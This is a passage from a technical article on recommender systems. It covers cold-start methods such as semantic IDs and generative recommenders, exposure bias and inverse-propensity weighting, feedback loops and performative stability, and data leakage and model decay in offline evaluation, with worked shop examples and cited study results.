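*DropoutNet* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) solves this by randomly hiding embeddings during training. The model gets both the backpack's embedding and its description in some rows, and only the description in others, so it has to learn to predict with or without the embedding. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer found the method not very novel because they considered it common sense to make training data resemble test data.

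By the reviewer's reasoning, the method should also fail on new products whose descriptions are unlike those already in the log. Hiding embeddings teaches the model to use descriptions, but only of the kinds it has seen there, so a backpack with its embedding hidden is a good stand-in for a new backpack but a poor one for a tablet pen.

### Codes that similar products share

Another approach gives each product a code based on its content, so that similar products share parts of their codes. Researchers call these codes semantic IDs. The model can then apply what it has learned about each part from older products to a new product.

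*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender called TIGER that uses such codes. For each product, the researchers wrote a sentence containing its title, price, brand and category, and a language model turned the sentence into 768 numbers. A second model compressed these to 32 numbers, then converted the 32 numbers to a code in three steps. At each step it picked the nearest of 256 stored lists of numbers, recorded which list it had picked, subtracted that list, and passed the remainder to the next step. This produced a code such as (7, 1, 4). A fourth number distinguished products whose first three were the same.

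Suppose, for simplicity, that a product's content is a single number, 47. The first step picks the nearest of 0, 20, 40 and 60, which is 40, leaving a remainder of 7. The second step picks the value nearest to that remainder from −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, which is 8, so the code is (40, 8). Similar products usually share part of their codes. For example, a product at 44 gets (40, 4), which has the same first part. But products at 49 and 51 get (40, 8) and (60, −8), which have no part in common, even though 49 and 51 are closer than 44 and 47.

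TIGER recommends a product by generating its code one part at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence. To test it on new products, Rajput and colleagues used data on Amazon beauty products and removed 5% of the test products from the training data. When TIGER generated a code, they added any removed product whose code had the same first three parts to the list of candidates. They also had to set a cap on the share of recommendations that could be new products. With a cap of 10% or more, TIGER did better than a method that recommended the products with the most similar content.

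Singh and colleagues instead kept YouTube's ranking model, which scores candidate videos, and replaced each video's arbitrary ID with embeddings for pieces of an eight-part code. They trained the model on several days of data and tested it on the next day, with a separate score for videos introduced that day. The best version, which used longer pieces for combinations that occurred often, predicted clicks better than arbitrary IDs did, both overall and on the new videos. Simpler versions did worse overall than arbitrary IDs when the model had no access to viewers' watch histories.

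How much a recommender can use data from other videos for a new one depends on how much of their codes match. Typically, 150,000 to 450,000 videos had the same first part, 20 to 150 had the same first two, and 1 to 5 had the same first three. Matching the first part therefore provides plenty of data about a broad topic, while matching all three provides more specific data from almost no other videos.

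### Generative recommenders on new products

Zhang and colleagues also tested eight generative recommenders, which produce a product's identifier instead of scoring a list of candidates. The table gives results on Amazon toys for five of these and for SASRec. Each figure is the percentage of customers' choices that were in the recommender's top ten.

| Recommender | How it identifies a product | Products in training | New products |
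|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Its own embedding | 6.75% | 0.12% |
| P5 | An arbitrary ID | 4.31% | 0.00% |
| TIGER | A code based on content | 7.12% | 0.31% |
| LC-Rec | A code based on content | 7.56% | 0.55% |
| OneRec | A code based on content | 8.02% | 0.43% |
| TID | Its title | 4.16% | 3.12% |

Recommenders that used codes did well on familiar toys but almost as badly as SASRec on new ones. Titles worked much better than codes for new toys, probably because the underlying language model had already learned what the words meant. For familiar toys, titles were about half as good as OneRec's codes, perhaps because many different toys have similar titles. The advantage of titles for new items depends on how informative they are. On a collection of short videos, TID found 1.21% of the new items, compared with 0.78% for OneRec.

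Whether TID or OneRec is better for a shop depends on what share of its customers' choices are new products. On the toy figures, TID would do better overall only if that share were more than about 59%. That would be high for a shop that updates its model every week, but not for one that goes years without updating it. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another set of Amazon toy data, 91% of the choices in the test periods were of products absent from training.

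Larger language models improved TIGER only slightly on new products in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Adding reinforcement learning lowered OneRec's figure for new toys from 0.45% to 0.43%, but the test included only 133 new toys, so this small difference may be due to chance.

These results look much worse for TIGER than those of Rajput and colleagues, but the tests were different. Rajput and colleagues added new products to the candidates whenever the first three parts of the code matched. Peng and colleagues required TIGER to generate the complete code, and they used only products that appeared after the training period. In their data on Amazon sports goods, 59.5% of the new products had at least one code part that no product in training had used, and TIGER found none of these. It did best on the 0.2% of new products that shared their first three parts with an older product, finding about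 1% of them in its top 20.

Besides choosing the wrong general type of product, TIGER also struggled to identify new items within the right type. Using data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, Peng and colleagues gave TIGER the first two parts of the correct code. It completed the code correctly for 75% of the familiar items but only 1.5% of the new ones.

Next, they kept the part of TIGER that represents customers but had it score candidates instead of generating codes. For sports goods, the share of cases in which the top 20 included at least one new product the customer chose rose from 0.02% to 1.39%. On one Weibo dataset, the same change reduced this measure for familiar items from 76% to 33%.

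The difference between scoring and generating may explain why companies report better results with semantic IDs than those in these tests. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta improved performance on new items, but these systems use the codes as inputs to a model that ranks candidates. A ranking model can score a product sensibly even when part of its code is unfamiliar, whereas a generative model has to produce every part correctly. YouTube has also launched a generative recommender built from a language model, which *PLUM* (2025) describes as the team's first neural model without large embedding tables. Removing the tables avoids the problem of untrained embeddings, but the recommender still has to generate the codes of new videos.

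Codes whose parts depend less on one another may help. Zhang and colleagues found that building TIGER's codes this way improved its results on new products without making it worse on familiar ones, and a similar change helped in Peng and colleagues' tests. But such codes aren't enough by themselves. DiffGRM, another recommender that uses them, found only 0.22% of the new toys, fewer than the standard TIGER.

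A shop could also ask a general-purpose language model to compare the pen's description with what a customer has bought, but that can take too long while the customer is waiting. In an experiment in *GenCAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reordering recommendations with a language model took about 5.4 seconds per user. The paper's own method used the language model only in advance and took less than a millisecond.

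### A trial of the tablet pen

With all of these methods, the shop guesses about the pen from other products. It can also show the pen to some students and count the clicks. Suppose it does this on 200 student visits in the second October, when students click on the lunchbox 6% of the time. Showing the lunchbox on those visits would get about 12 clicks.

| Pen's click rate | Clicks on the pen in 200 visits | Compared with the lunchbox | Gain per 100 student visits afterwards |
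|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 12 more | 6 clicks |
| 1% | 2 | 10 fewer | None, because the shop returns to the lunchbox |

If these are the only two possibilities and p is the probability of the good one, the trial and the N student visits after it gain on average:

p × (12 + 0.06N) − (1 − p) × 10 clicks

If the shop closed right after the trial, p would have to be above 45% for the trial to be worthwhile. With 1,000 more student visits to come, 12% is enough. A recommender that considers only the next click would never try a product it expected to do worse than the lunchbox, even though the trial might gain many times more clicks than it lost. Predictions from content are still useful because they help the shop choose which new products to try first.

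The shop can often stop a bad trial early. A pen with a 1% click rate has about a 60% chance of getting no clicks in its first 50 visits, while a pen with a 12% rate gets none in about one trial in 600. Stopping then loses the shop about 3 clicks instead of 10. Small differences are harder to detect. A pen with a true click rate of 7% is better than the lunchbox, but about a third of the time it would get 12 clicks or fewer in 200 visits, and the shop might wrongly reject it.

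If the pen succeeds, it also raises the standard for the next new product. The shop would now give up 24 expected clicks to run another trial of the same size, so testing a product with a 1% click rate would mean a net loss of 22 clicks instead of 10. A second product with a 12% click rate would add no clicks unless different students liked it.

The pen gets a trained embedding when the shop next updates the model, though Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, note that retraining on all the data is often too slow to keep up with changes. Even then, a trial on students leaves the pen's score for parents uncertain. If the pen's embedding is (a, b), the trial shows only that 2a + b = 12. Both (6, 0) and (4, 4) fit that result, but the first predicts that 6% of parents will click and the second predicts 12%. A small penalty on large numbers would lead the model to choose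 (4.8, 2.4), which gives parents a score of 9.6. The model would then recommend the pen to parents over the lunchbox, even though no parent has seen the pen.

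## How the recommender changes the data it learns from

In August, the shop chose at random which product to show, so its log covers both products for both kinds of customer. The model trained on that log shows parents only the lunchbox, and from then on the log gains no rows in which a parent is shown the backpack. Suppose parents' click rate for the backpack rises from 5% to 9% in November. They click on the lunchbox 6% of the time, so switching would gain the shop 3 clicks per 100 parent visits. The shop cannot learn this from the log, however many visits the log covers.

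This problem is called exposure bias. Because of it, the shop soon notices when a product it recommends becomes less popular, but not when a product it has stopped recommending becomes more popular. If parents' click rate for the lunchbox fell to 3%, for example, the shop would see the drop in thousands of new rows.

A log that contains only clicks makes this worse. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the recorded response as exposure times relevance, where each is 0 or 1. A missing click can therefore mean that the customer either saw the product and ignored it or never saw it. A model that treats every missing click as a lack of interest would learn from November's data that parents click on backpacks 0% of the time, which is further from the truth than the old estimate of 5%.

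### Testing at random

The simplest remedy is to keep showing the backpack to a few parents. Suppose parents make 10,000 visits in November and the shop shows them the backpack on a random 5% of these. At the old click rate of 5%, those 500 visits would bring 25 clicks, with a standard error of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.9. If they bring 45 instead, that is about 4 standard errors higher, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

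To decide whether to switch, the shop should compare the backpack with the lunchbox, which would have received about 30 clicks on the same visits. The backpack's 45 clicks are still 2.8 standard errors above that. If nothing had changed, the shop would have lost 5 clicks by running the test. Instead, it gains 15 from the test but loses 285 by showing the lunchbox on the other 9,500 visits, which is a good reason to look at the results before the end of the month.

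The shop could end the trial of the tablet pen once it knew whether students liked the pen, but it has to continue this test for as long as parents' tastes might change. A smaller test would use fewer visits but be less informative. If the shop showed the backpack on only 1% of visits, it would get about 9 clicks instead of 5, a difference of less than 2 standard errors.

A large catalogue makes random testing much harder. If the shop spread 500 visits evenly over 1,000 products, each product would appear on average once every two tests. The shop would probably have to limit the test to products with a reasonable chance of success, and it would learn nothing about the rest.

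### Correcting for exposure

With random tests, the shop also knows how likely each customer was to see each product, and it can use those probabilities to correct its averages. Suppose there are 10,000 visits, with August's customers and click rates, and the model shows the backpack to students 95% of the time and to parents 5% of the time. The shop wants to know what the click rate would be if everyone saw the backpack.

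| | Visits | Visits with the backpack | Clicks on it | Clicks divided by the probability of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6,000 | 5,700 | 570 | 570 / 0.95 = 600 |
| Parents | 4,000 | 200 | 10 | 10 / 0.05 = 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,900 | 580 | 800 |

The click rate in the log is 580 / 5,900 = 9.8%, which is too high because most of the rows come from students. Dividing each group's clicks by its probability of seeing the backpack gives 800 / 10,000 = 8%, the correct figure.

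This method is called inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity, p, is the probability that the log contains the response in a given case. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the method to recommenders from medical statistics, where researchers use it to estimate a drug's effect when some patients were more likely than others to receive it. They apply it to a model's losses:

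weighted loss = (1/N) × the sum of L / p over the observed cases

L is the loss in one case, and N is the total number of cases, including those the log doesn't contain. A case adds L / p to the sum with probability p and adds nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is p × (L / p) = L. The weighted loss therefore equals, on average, the loss over all N cases. A shop can use it to evaluate a model or minimize it to train one.

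Weighting makes little difference to a model that stores a separate click rate for each of the shop's four customer-product pairs, because showing parents fewer backpacks doesn't change how often they click on the ones they see. Weighting matters more for models that share numbers between customers and products, since these tend to fit common cases at the expense of rare ones.

The correction fails if p is zero for some cases. If the shop never showed parents the backpack and always showed it to students, the weighted estimate would be 600 / 10,000 = 6% instead of 8%, because there would be no clicks from parents to weight.

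Very small probabilities also make the estimate vary more by chance. In the table, each parent's click counts 20 times, and there could easily be 7 or 13 of these clicks instead of 10, which would move the estimated click rate by 0.6 points. If parents saw the backpack on only 1% of visits, each of their clicks would count 100 times and the typical error would be about 1.4 points. Schnabel and colleagues note that deliberately overstating the smallest probabilities can help, because the estimate then varies less, though it is no longer exactly right on average.

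Finally, exposure can depend on something the shop doesn't record, such as a friend's recommendation. Suppose parents see the backpack only when a friend sends them a link, which happens on 200 of 4,000 visits (5%), and they click on the backpack on 15% of those visits. The shop could correctly estimate p as 5%, but weighting would make these 200 unusual visits represent all 4,000, and the shop would conclude that 15% of all parents would click.

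To test the method, Schnabel and colleagues needed data in which they knew every rating. They took 100,000 real movie ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones, and hid about 95% of the result. A 4- or 5-star rating was 64 times as likely to remain visible as a 1-star rating. They then made two sets of predictions by copying the true ratings and adding the same number of mistakes to each.

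| Mistakes in the predictions | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1-star ratings changed to 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some 4-star ratings changed to 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first set is about four times worse, since its mistakes are each off by 4 stars instead of 1. But those mistakes are in ratings that are nearly always hidden, so the unweighted estimate makes it look much better than the second set.

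Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting never did worse than leaving the ratings unweighted, even when they made the propensity estimates worse by calculating them from less data. But they still correctly assumed that visibility depended only on the rating, so the test doesn't show what happens when exposure has an unrecorded cause.

### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

The best real data for studying this bias come from LaunchCast, Yahoo's former internet radio service. Listeners rated songs from 1 to 5 stars, and the ratings influenced what the service played for them. In 2006, researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) used 54,000 of these ratings, from 5,400 people, along with about 250,000 ratings from normal use.

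High ratings were far less common for the random songs in the survey than for the songs people rated in normal use. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the log contained 22.5% of the 5-star ratings that listeners would have given if they had rated every song, but only 1.4% of the 1-star ratings. In the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings mostly agreed, so people didn't seem to be harsher in the survey.

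Part of the difference comes from listeners' choices about what to rate. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But 78% said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved, and this gap is much too small to explain why 5-star ratings were 16 times as likely to be in the log. A more likely explanation is that LaunchCast rarely played songs its listeners would have hated, which would make much of the bias a result of the recommender's success.

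Marlin and colleagues trained a model on the normal ratings and tested it on the random songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. The error fell to 0.71 when they gave the model the probability that each kind of rating would be in the log, which they had estimated partly from random ratings by only 400 listeners. The model improved much less when it estimated these probabilities mainly from the biased log, and it tended to predict that nearly all the missing ratings were 2 stars.

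The choice of test songs also affected which model looked best. Marlin and Zemel found that a standard model predicted ratings better than models that corrected for missing ratings when tested on songs that listeners had chosen to rate, but worse when tested on random songs. Random songs are the more relevant test for a recommender, because it chooses among songs that a listener hasn't rated.

Schnabel and colleagues' weighting method also reduced the mean squared error on random songs in the Yahoo data from 1.89 to 0.99. They repeated the test with 290 people, who each rated 24 coats they had looked at in an online shop and 16 chosen at random. This time the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. They had estimated the propensities for Yahoo from 5% of the random ratings, but for the coats they had to use customer and product features. This may be one reason weighting helped less with the coats,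 although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

### Training on the results of earlier recommendations

Exposure bias can build up when a shop retrains its model repeatedly. In the harsher October, the shop's August model still shows students the backpack, and they click on it 4% of the time. Suppose the shop retrains on October's log alone and keeps its earlier customer embeddings, (2, 1) for students and (1, 2) for parents. The log has no rows about parents and the backpack, so the backpack's embedding only has to give students a score of 4. With a small penalty on large numbers, training produces (1.6, 0.8), which gives parents a score of 3.2. The prediction for parents has fallen from 5% to 3.2% because students lost interest.

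The new model doesn't recommend the backpack to anyone, so November's log and every later one will contain no backpack rows. When students want backpacks again the following August, the shop won't find out unless it still has the old data or runs a random test.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates many rounds of retraining. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user chose one item per step, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them about six times as much.

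They compared four kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item content, friends' choices and embeddings, with a random list and an ideal list that ranked items by their true value to each user. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and watched the next 50. In the other, they trained it after ten steps and then retrained it at every step. They ran each simulation ten times with different random numbers and averaged the results.

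The researchers measured how similar two users' behavior was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each result with the similarity under the ideal list. After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar, but only briefly. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made users more similar than the ideal list did, and the effect grew over time without a matching gain in how much users liked their choices. The users whose choices became most similar to others' also tended to get the least value from what they chose.

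These results depend partly on which users one compares. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, and these pairs could change every time they retrained it. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) shows that pairing users by their true tastes can lead to a quite different conclusion about which recommenders make people too similar. But this criticism doesn't apply to random pairs, which Chaney and colleagues also compared, and again all four recommenders made behavior more similar than the ideal list did. The popularity recommender had the largest effect and the content recommender the smallest.

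Chaney and colleagues also briefly tried weighting the data to correct for exposure. With repeated retraining, this increased the value users got from their choices and made their behavior less similar.

Recommenders built on language models may be vulnerable to the same loop. One way to train them is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of items, one the customer chose and one they didn't. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* that this training made models recommend the most popular items more often and the least popular ones less often. If a shop then trained on the resulting clicks, the popular items would have an even greater advantage. But Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of one round of training on recorded data, and Chaney and colleagues simulated their users. Neither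 study shows how strong the loop is on a real platform, where people also find products through searches, advertisements and friends.

### When retraining settles down

The recommender can affect customers' responses as well as which responses the shop records. This may partly explain why Netflix customers were better matched with their movies after early 2004. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

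In the shop, a product's click rate might depend on its position on the page. Suppose the shop gives products with higher predicted click rates better positions, doesn't record the positions, and gets this result for the backpack:

true click rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted click rate

A model that predicts 5% leads to a true rate of 6.5%. The shop retrains, the new model predicts 6.5%, and the true rate rises to 7.25%. After the next retraining, the true rate is about 7.6%. The predictions approach 8%. A model that predicts 8% leads to a true rate of 8%, so retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

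They proved that repeated retraining always settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error in this example, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1. Here it is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction. If ε were 1.2, the true rate would go from 10% to 16% to 23% and keep rising until the formula no longer made sense.

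The proof assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out seasonal changes and any others with an outside cause. It also requires the loss to curve upward everywhere, as squared error does here. The loss of a large neural network, as a function of its parameters, generally doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining may still settle down in such cases.

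Choosing only the product with the highest score can keep retraining from settling on one policy. Suppose parents click on the backpack 9% of the time when they rarely see it, but tire of it and click only 5% of the time when the shop shows it regularly. They click on the lunchbox 6% of the time, however often they see it. In a month when the shop recommends the backpack, its click rate falls to 5%, so the next model recommends the lunchbox. Parents then click on the backpack 9% of the time in a small random test, and the shop switches back. Neither policy is stable, and in this example the random test keeps the cycle going.

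*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes two more recent results. When feedback is too strong for the theorem but changes smoothly with the model, a stable model exists, but finding it can be computationally very hard. Even when the data change abruptly, the shop can get approximate stability by updating its model with a method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picking at random among all the versions it has produced. In the parents' case, this would mean sometimes recommending the backpack and sometimes the lunchbox.

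A stable model may not have the lowest loss, and lowering the loss can reduce clicks. The stable prediction of 8% for the backpack has an expected squared error of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. If the shop predicted 0% instead, the backpack would get a worse position, its true click rate would be 4%, and the expected squared error would fall to 0.04. The second model has the lower loss because clicks are rarer, even though its prediction is wrong and the shop gets half as many clicks.

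Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between the stable model and the model with the lowest loss is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when feedback is weak. With stronger feedback, the stable model can be much worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, when each model's loss is measured on the data that result from using it. This happens when ε is between γ / (2β) and γ / β, so the condition for convergence still holds.

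The shop's November model is also stable in this sense. It shows parents only the lunchbox and correctly predicts that they will click on it 6% of the time, so the log gains no data that could change its prediction of 5% for the backpack. Retraining can keep returning the same model, while the shop loses 3 clicks on every 100 parent visits. With the random test, the log also includes parents who were shown the backpack. They click on it 9% of the time, so the old model is no longer the best fit to its own data.

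## Why a good test score can mislead

Suppose that at the end of August the shop holds back 10,000 random visits on which it showed the backpack, and trains its model on the rest of the log. The model predicts clicks on 8% of the held-back visits, and the actual rate is also 8%. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 0.27 percentage points, so the shop can be confident about August. In the harsher October, showing everyone the backpack gets clicks on 4.7% of visits, 3.3 points below the prediction.

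A random split is still useful for rejecting models that have only memorized their training rows, because a model that can't predict held-back August visits is unlikely to do better in October.

But a random split can also hide a change that is already in the log. Suppose the log covers August, when students click on the backpack 10% of the time, and October, when they click on it 4% of the time. Each month has the same total number of visits, and every visitor sees the backpack. Two-thirds of the student visits come from August, so the students' average click rate is (2/3) × 10% + (1/3) × 4% = 8%. A model trained on a random part of this log predicts 8% for students, which matches their click rate in the held-back visits. The shop would keep showing students the backpack, although they now click on it 4% of the time and on the lunchbox 6%.

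### Splitting by date

With a time split, the shop would train on August, test on October, and find that the model predicts a 10% click rate for students who click 4% of the time. The split reveals this error only because the test period contains the change. If the shop trained on the first half of August and tested on the second half, the model would pass.

*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a real example. The researchers measured what share of the pairs of items that people chose one after the other in the test data also occurred in the training data. In a dataset called Coveo, this share was about the same whether they split the data by time or ignored the date. Coveo covers only 18 days, which the researchers considered too short for behavior to change much.

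The shop can imitate some changes before they happen. If it picks held-back August visits so that students make 30% of them, the backpack's click rate is 6.5%, as in the milder October. Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide software for tests like this in *RGRecSys*. In their example, 74% of the people in the training data were men, and every recommender they tried did worse when they made the test data half men and half women. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result because they had used one small set of movie ratings. The method also can't imitate a change in taste. Any mix of August's students and parents gives a click rate between 5% and 10%, so the shop could not have found the 4.7% rate this way.

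A time split can also test a model on data from too long after its training period. Researchers often put the last 10% of the records in the test set, however long a period that covers. *SplitLight* (2026) points out that in MovieLens-1M, a popular set of movie ratings, it covers more than two years, or 76% of the dataset's timespan. That might be a fair test of a model that nobody ever updates, but a shop that retrains every week needs to know how the model does in the following week.

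### Learning from the future

Most academic tests of recommenders don't split their data by date. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers from 2022–2024 on recommenders that predict a customer's next choice. In 77.3% of them, the researchers held back each customer's last choice for testing and trained on the rest. This keeps each customer's choices in order, but it ignores the order of events across different customers.

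Suppose a student bought a backpack and then, on her last visit, in August, a lunchbox. Other students who bought the backpack came back in October for the tablet pen and in November for something else. The test holds back only their November purchases, so the model learns from the October ones that backpack buyers also buy the pen. It might predict that the first student will buy a pen in August, two months before the shop sold any. This is data leakage, which means training on information that wouldn't have been available at the time of the prediction.

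In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of data leakage. They used ten years of data each on movies, local businesses, music and electronics. They tested four recommenders on the last choices of customers who left in year five, training each recommender first on data up to the end of that year and then adding the later years one at a time.

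When trained on data from after a customer's choice, all four recommenders suggested products that didn't exist at the time of that choice. These products made up 12% of SASRec's top-20 recommendations for music and 1.6% for movies when it trained on all ten years of data. The customer couldn't have chosen them, so leakage of later data can lower a test score as well as raise it. For NeuMF, a recommender based on a neural network, later data raised the share of correct choices in the top 20 by 40% to 66% on music, but on electronics the change ranged from a fall of 38% to a rise of 14%.

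Some of this is probably unrelated to time. The music test had only 829 choices and the electronics test only 652, so chance could have affected the scores a lot. The full ten years of music data also contain six times as many training rows as the first five years, and more data can help regardless of its date.

### Does the best model change?

A shop choosing between models may not care about the exact scores if the same model always wins. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the order of the four recommenders often changed, but in 16 of the 20 runs with later data, the recommender with the most correct choices in its top 20 was the same as in the run without later data.

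Gusak and colleagues compared several ways of testing three neural recommenders on eight datasets, with about 100 settings for each recommender. Their reference test split the data by time and had the model predict each later choice in turn from all the customer's earlier ones. They used Kendall's correlation, τ, to measure how closely the other tests ranked the models in the same order as the reference test. If there are no ties, two tests agree on the order of a share (1 + τ) / 2 of all pairs of models.

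| Test | Average correlation with the standard | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Time split, one random later choice | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| Time split, last choice | 0.83 | 91.5% |
| Each customer's last choice, ignoring dates | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| Time split, first later choice | 0.62 | 81% |
| Time split, all later choices at once | 0.43 | 71.5% |

Two of the time splits agreed with the standard less than the leaky test did, so preventing leakage isn't enough if the test involves a different task. A customer's first choice after the split date often follows a long absence. On Zvuk, a music service, the median gap before that first choice was four days, compared with about a minute before a typical choice.

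When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each recommender, the leaky test gave nearly the same rankings as the more realistic time splits. For beauty and sports products, the rankings were stable across all tests. But on MovieLens-1M, a version of SASRec ranked first on the standard test and last when it had to predict all later choices at once.

Other studies found that the winner often stays the same after a switch to a time split. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a simple method came first on five of six datasets with a time split, consistent with its results when the researchers ignored dates. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which is about predicting how widely posts and papers will spread, reports that switching from a random split to a time split changed the winner on one of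 four datasets and reordered the runners-up on the others. So a published ranking can help a shop choose which model to try first, but the published score is a poor guide to how well the model will do.

### How fast a model gets worse

Researchers at Spotify measured this over three years in *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026). They used the listening histories of about 10,000 users from 2015 to 2025, covering about 10 million tracks and podcasts. They trained HSTU, a generative recommender from Meta, on the data from before 1 January 2022, then tested how well it predicted what people played next.

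They reported NDCG@10, which gives more credit for ranking the right item higher. When there is one right item, the score is 1 / log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the top ten and 0 otherwise. An item in first place scores 1, in second place 0.63 and in tenth place 0.29. They also reported the hit rate, the share of cases with the right item anywhere in the top ten. The table shows both as fractions of their initial values.

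| Test period | NDCG@10 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 1 month | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| 1 year | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| 3 years | 0.691 | 0.630 |

The model lost 8.1% of its NDCG@10 in a month and only another 3.7 points by the one-year test. These figures are probably averages over each period, since the paper describes related tests as covering "up to" a week or a year after the cutoff. If so, and if each year is weighted equally, the average for the second and third years alone would be about 0.60.

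The early losses may not be typical. The training data ended on New Year's Eve, so some of the loss in January could come from people going back to their usual listening after the holidays. Testing several cutoff dates would help settle this. The paper also doesn't report what data the initial score came from. If that data predates the cutoff, the 3% loss in the first week might partly reflect a difference between the two tests.

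Gusak and colleagues' results suggest that a model can get worse much faster. They trained SASRec on reviews of beauty products, leaving out the last 61 days before the test period, and its NDCG@10 was 0.022. Retraining it with those days included raised the score to 0.040. The improvement doesn't seem to come from simply having more data. A model trained with recent reviews from most customers, but none from 1,024 chosen at random, also scored 0.040, and adding those customers' reviews made no difference. On Diginetica, an online shopping dataset, including the last 10 days raised the score only from 0.149 to 0.160.

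### New products or new tastes

The Spotify figures don't separate changes in taste from the arrival of new tracks, but they show how common new tracks would have to be to explain the whole loss. Suppose the model never predicts a new track correctly and is as good as ever on old ones. The percentage drop in its score would then equal the percentage of plays that are of new tracks. That share would have to be 8.1% for the one-month test, 11.8% for the one-year test and 30.9% for the three-year test. The paper doesn't report the real shares, but if they were lower, something else must have made the model worse, such as changing tastes or new users.

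Peng and colleagues scored new and familiar products separately. Across seven datasets, 25% to 95% of the test choices were products absent from the training data. On sports goods, SASRec's top 20 recommendations included the chosen product 5.0% of the time when it was familiar and 0.4% of the time when it was new. New products made up 95% of the choices there, so the overall score would be roughly 0.6% (0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 5.0%). If a change in taste halved the score on familiar products, the overall score would fall by about a fifth. It would fall by about as much if tastes stayed the same but new products' share of the choices rose from 95% to 98%. You therefore can't tell from the overall score which change has happened.

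To find out how much tastes have changed, a shop would need to track the model's score on familiar products as the model ages. Even that score could mislead, because some weeks are harder for any model to predict. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) describes a comparison that could help, between a model left unchanged throughout the test period and one retrained every day. If the shop made this comparison on familiar products alone, the gap between the two scores would show how much the older model had lost through age. Some of that gap could still come from the older model having little data on recently introduced products, so it wouldn't purely measure changes in taste.

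### What live tests add

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns customers to one of two models and compares how the two groups behave. Unlike a test on the log, it shows how people respond to products that the old model rarely showed them. Both models are also tested in the same season and on the same catalogue.

Results on recorded data often fail to predict how well a recommender will do with real users. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) cites eight studies in which the model with the best accuracy on recorded data didn't do best with real users, and three in which the recorded data did predict the result. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, found a closer relationship when they ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Better scores on recorded data generally meant better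 performance with simulated users, but the gains shrank as scores rose.

A small gain on recorded data can also come with a large gain in live use. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) reduced an ad-ranking model's error on recorded data by 0.81%. In a live test, the new model increased clicks by 2.96% and the value of the resulting sales and other conversions by 4.65%.

Live tests can pick the wrong model too. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that they can do so more often than tests on recorded data, even though they estimate each model's performance more accurately. The reason is that the error in a comparison depends on how the two models' errors are related:

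Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

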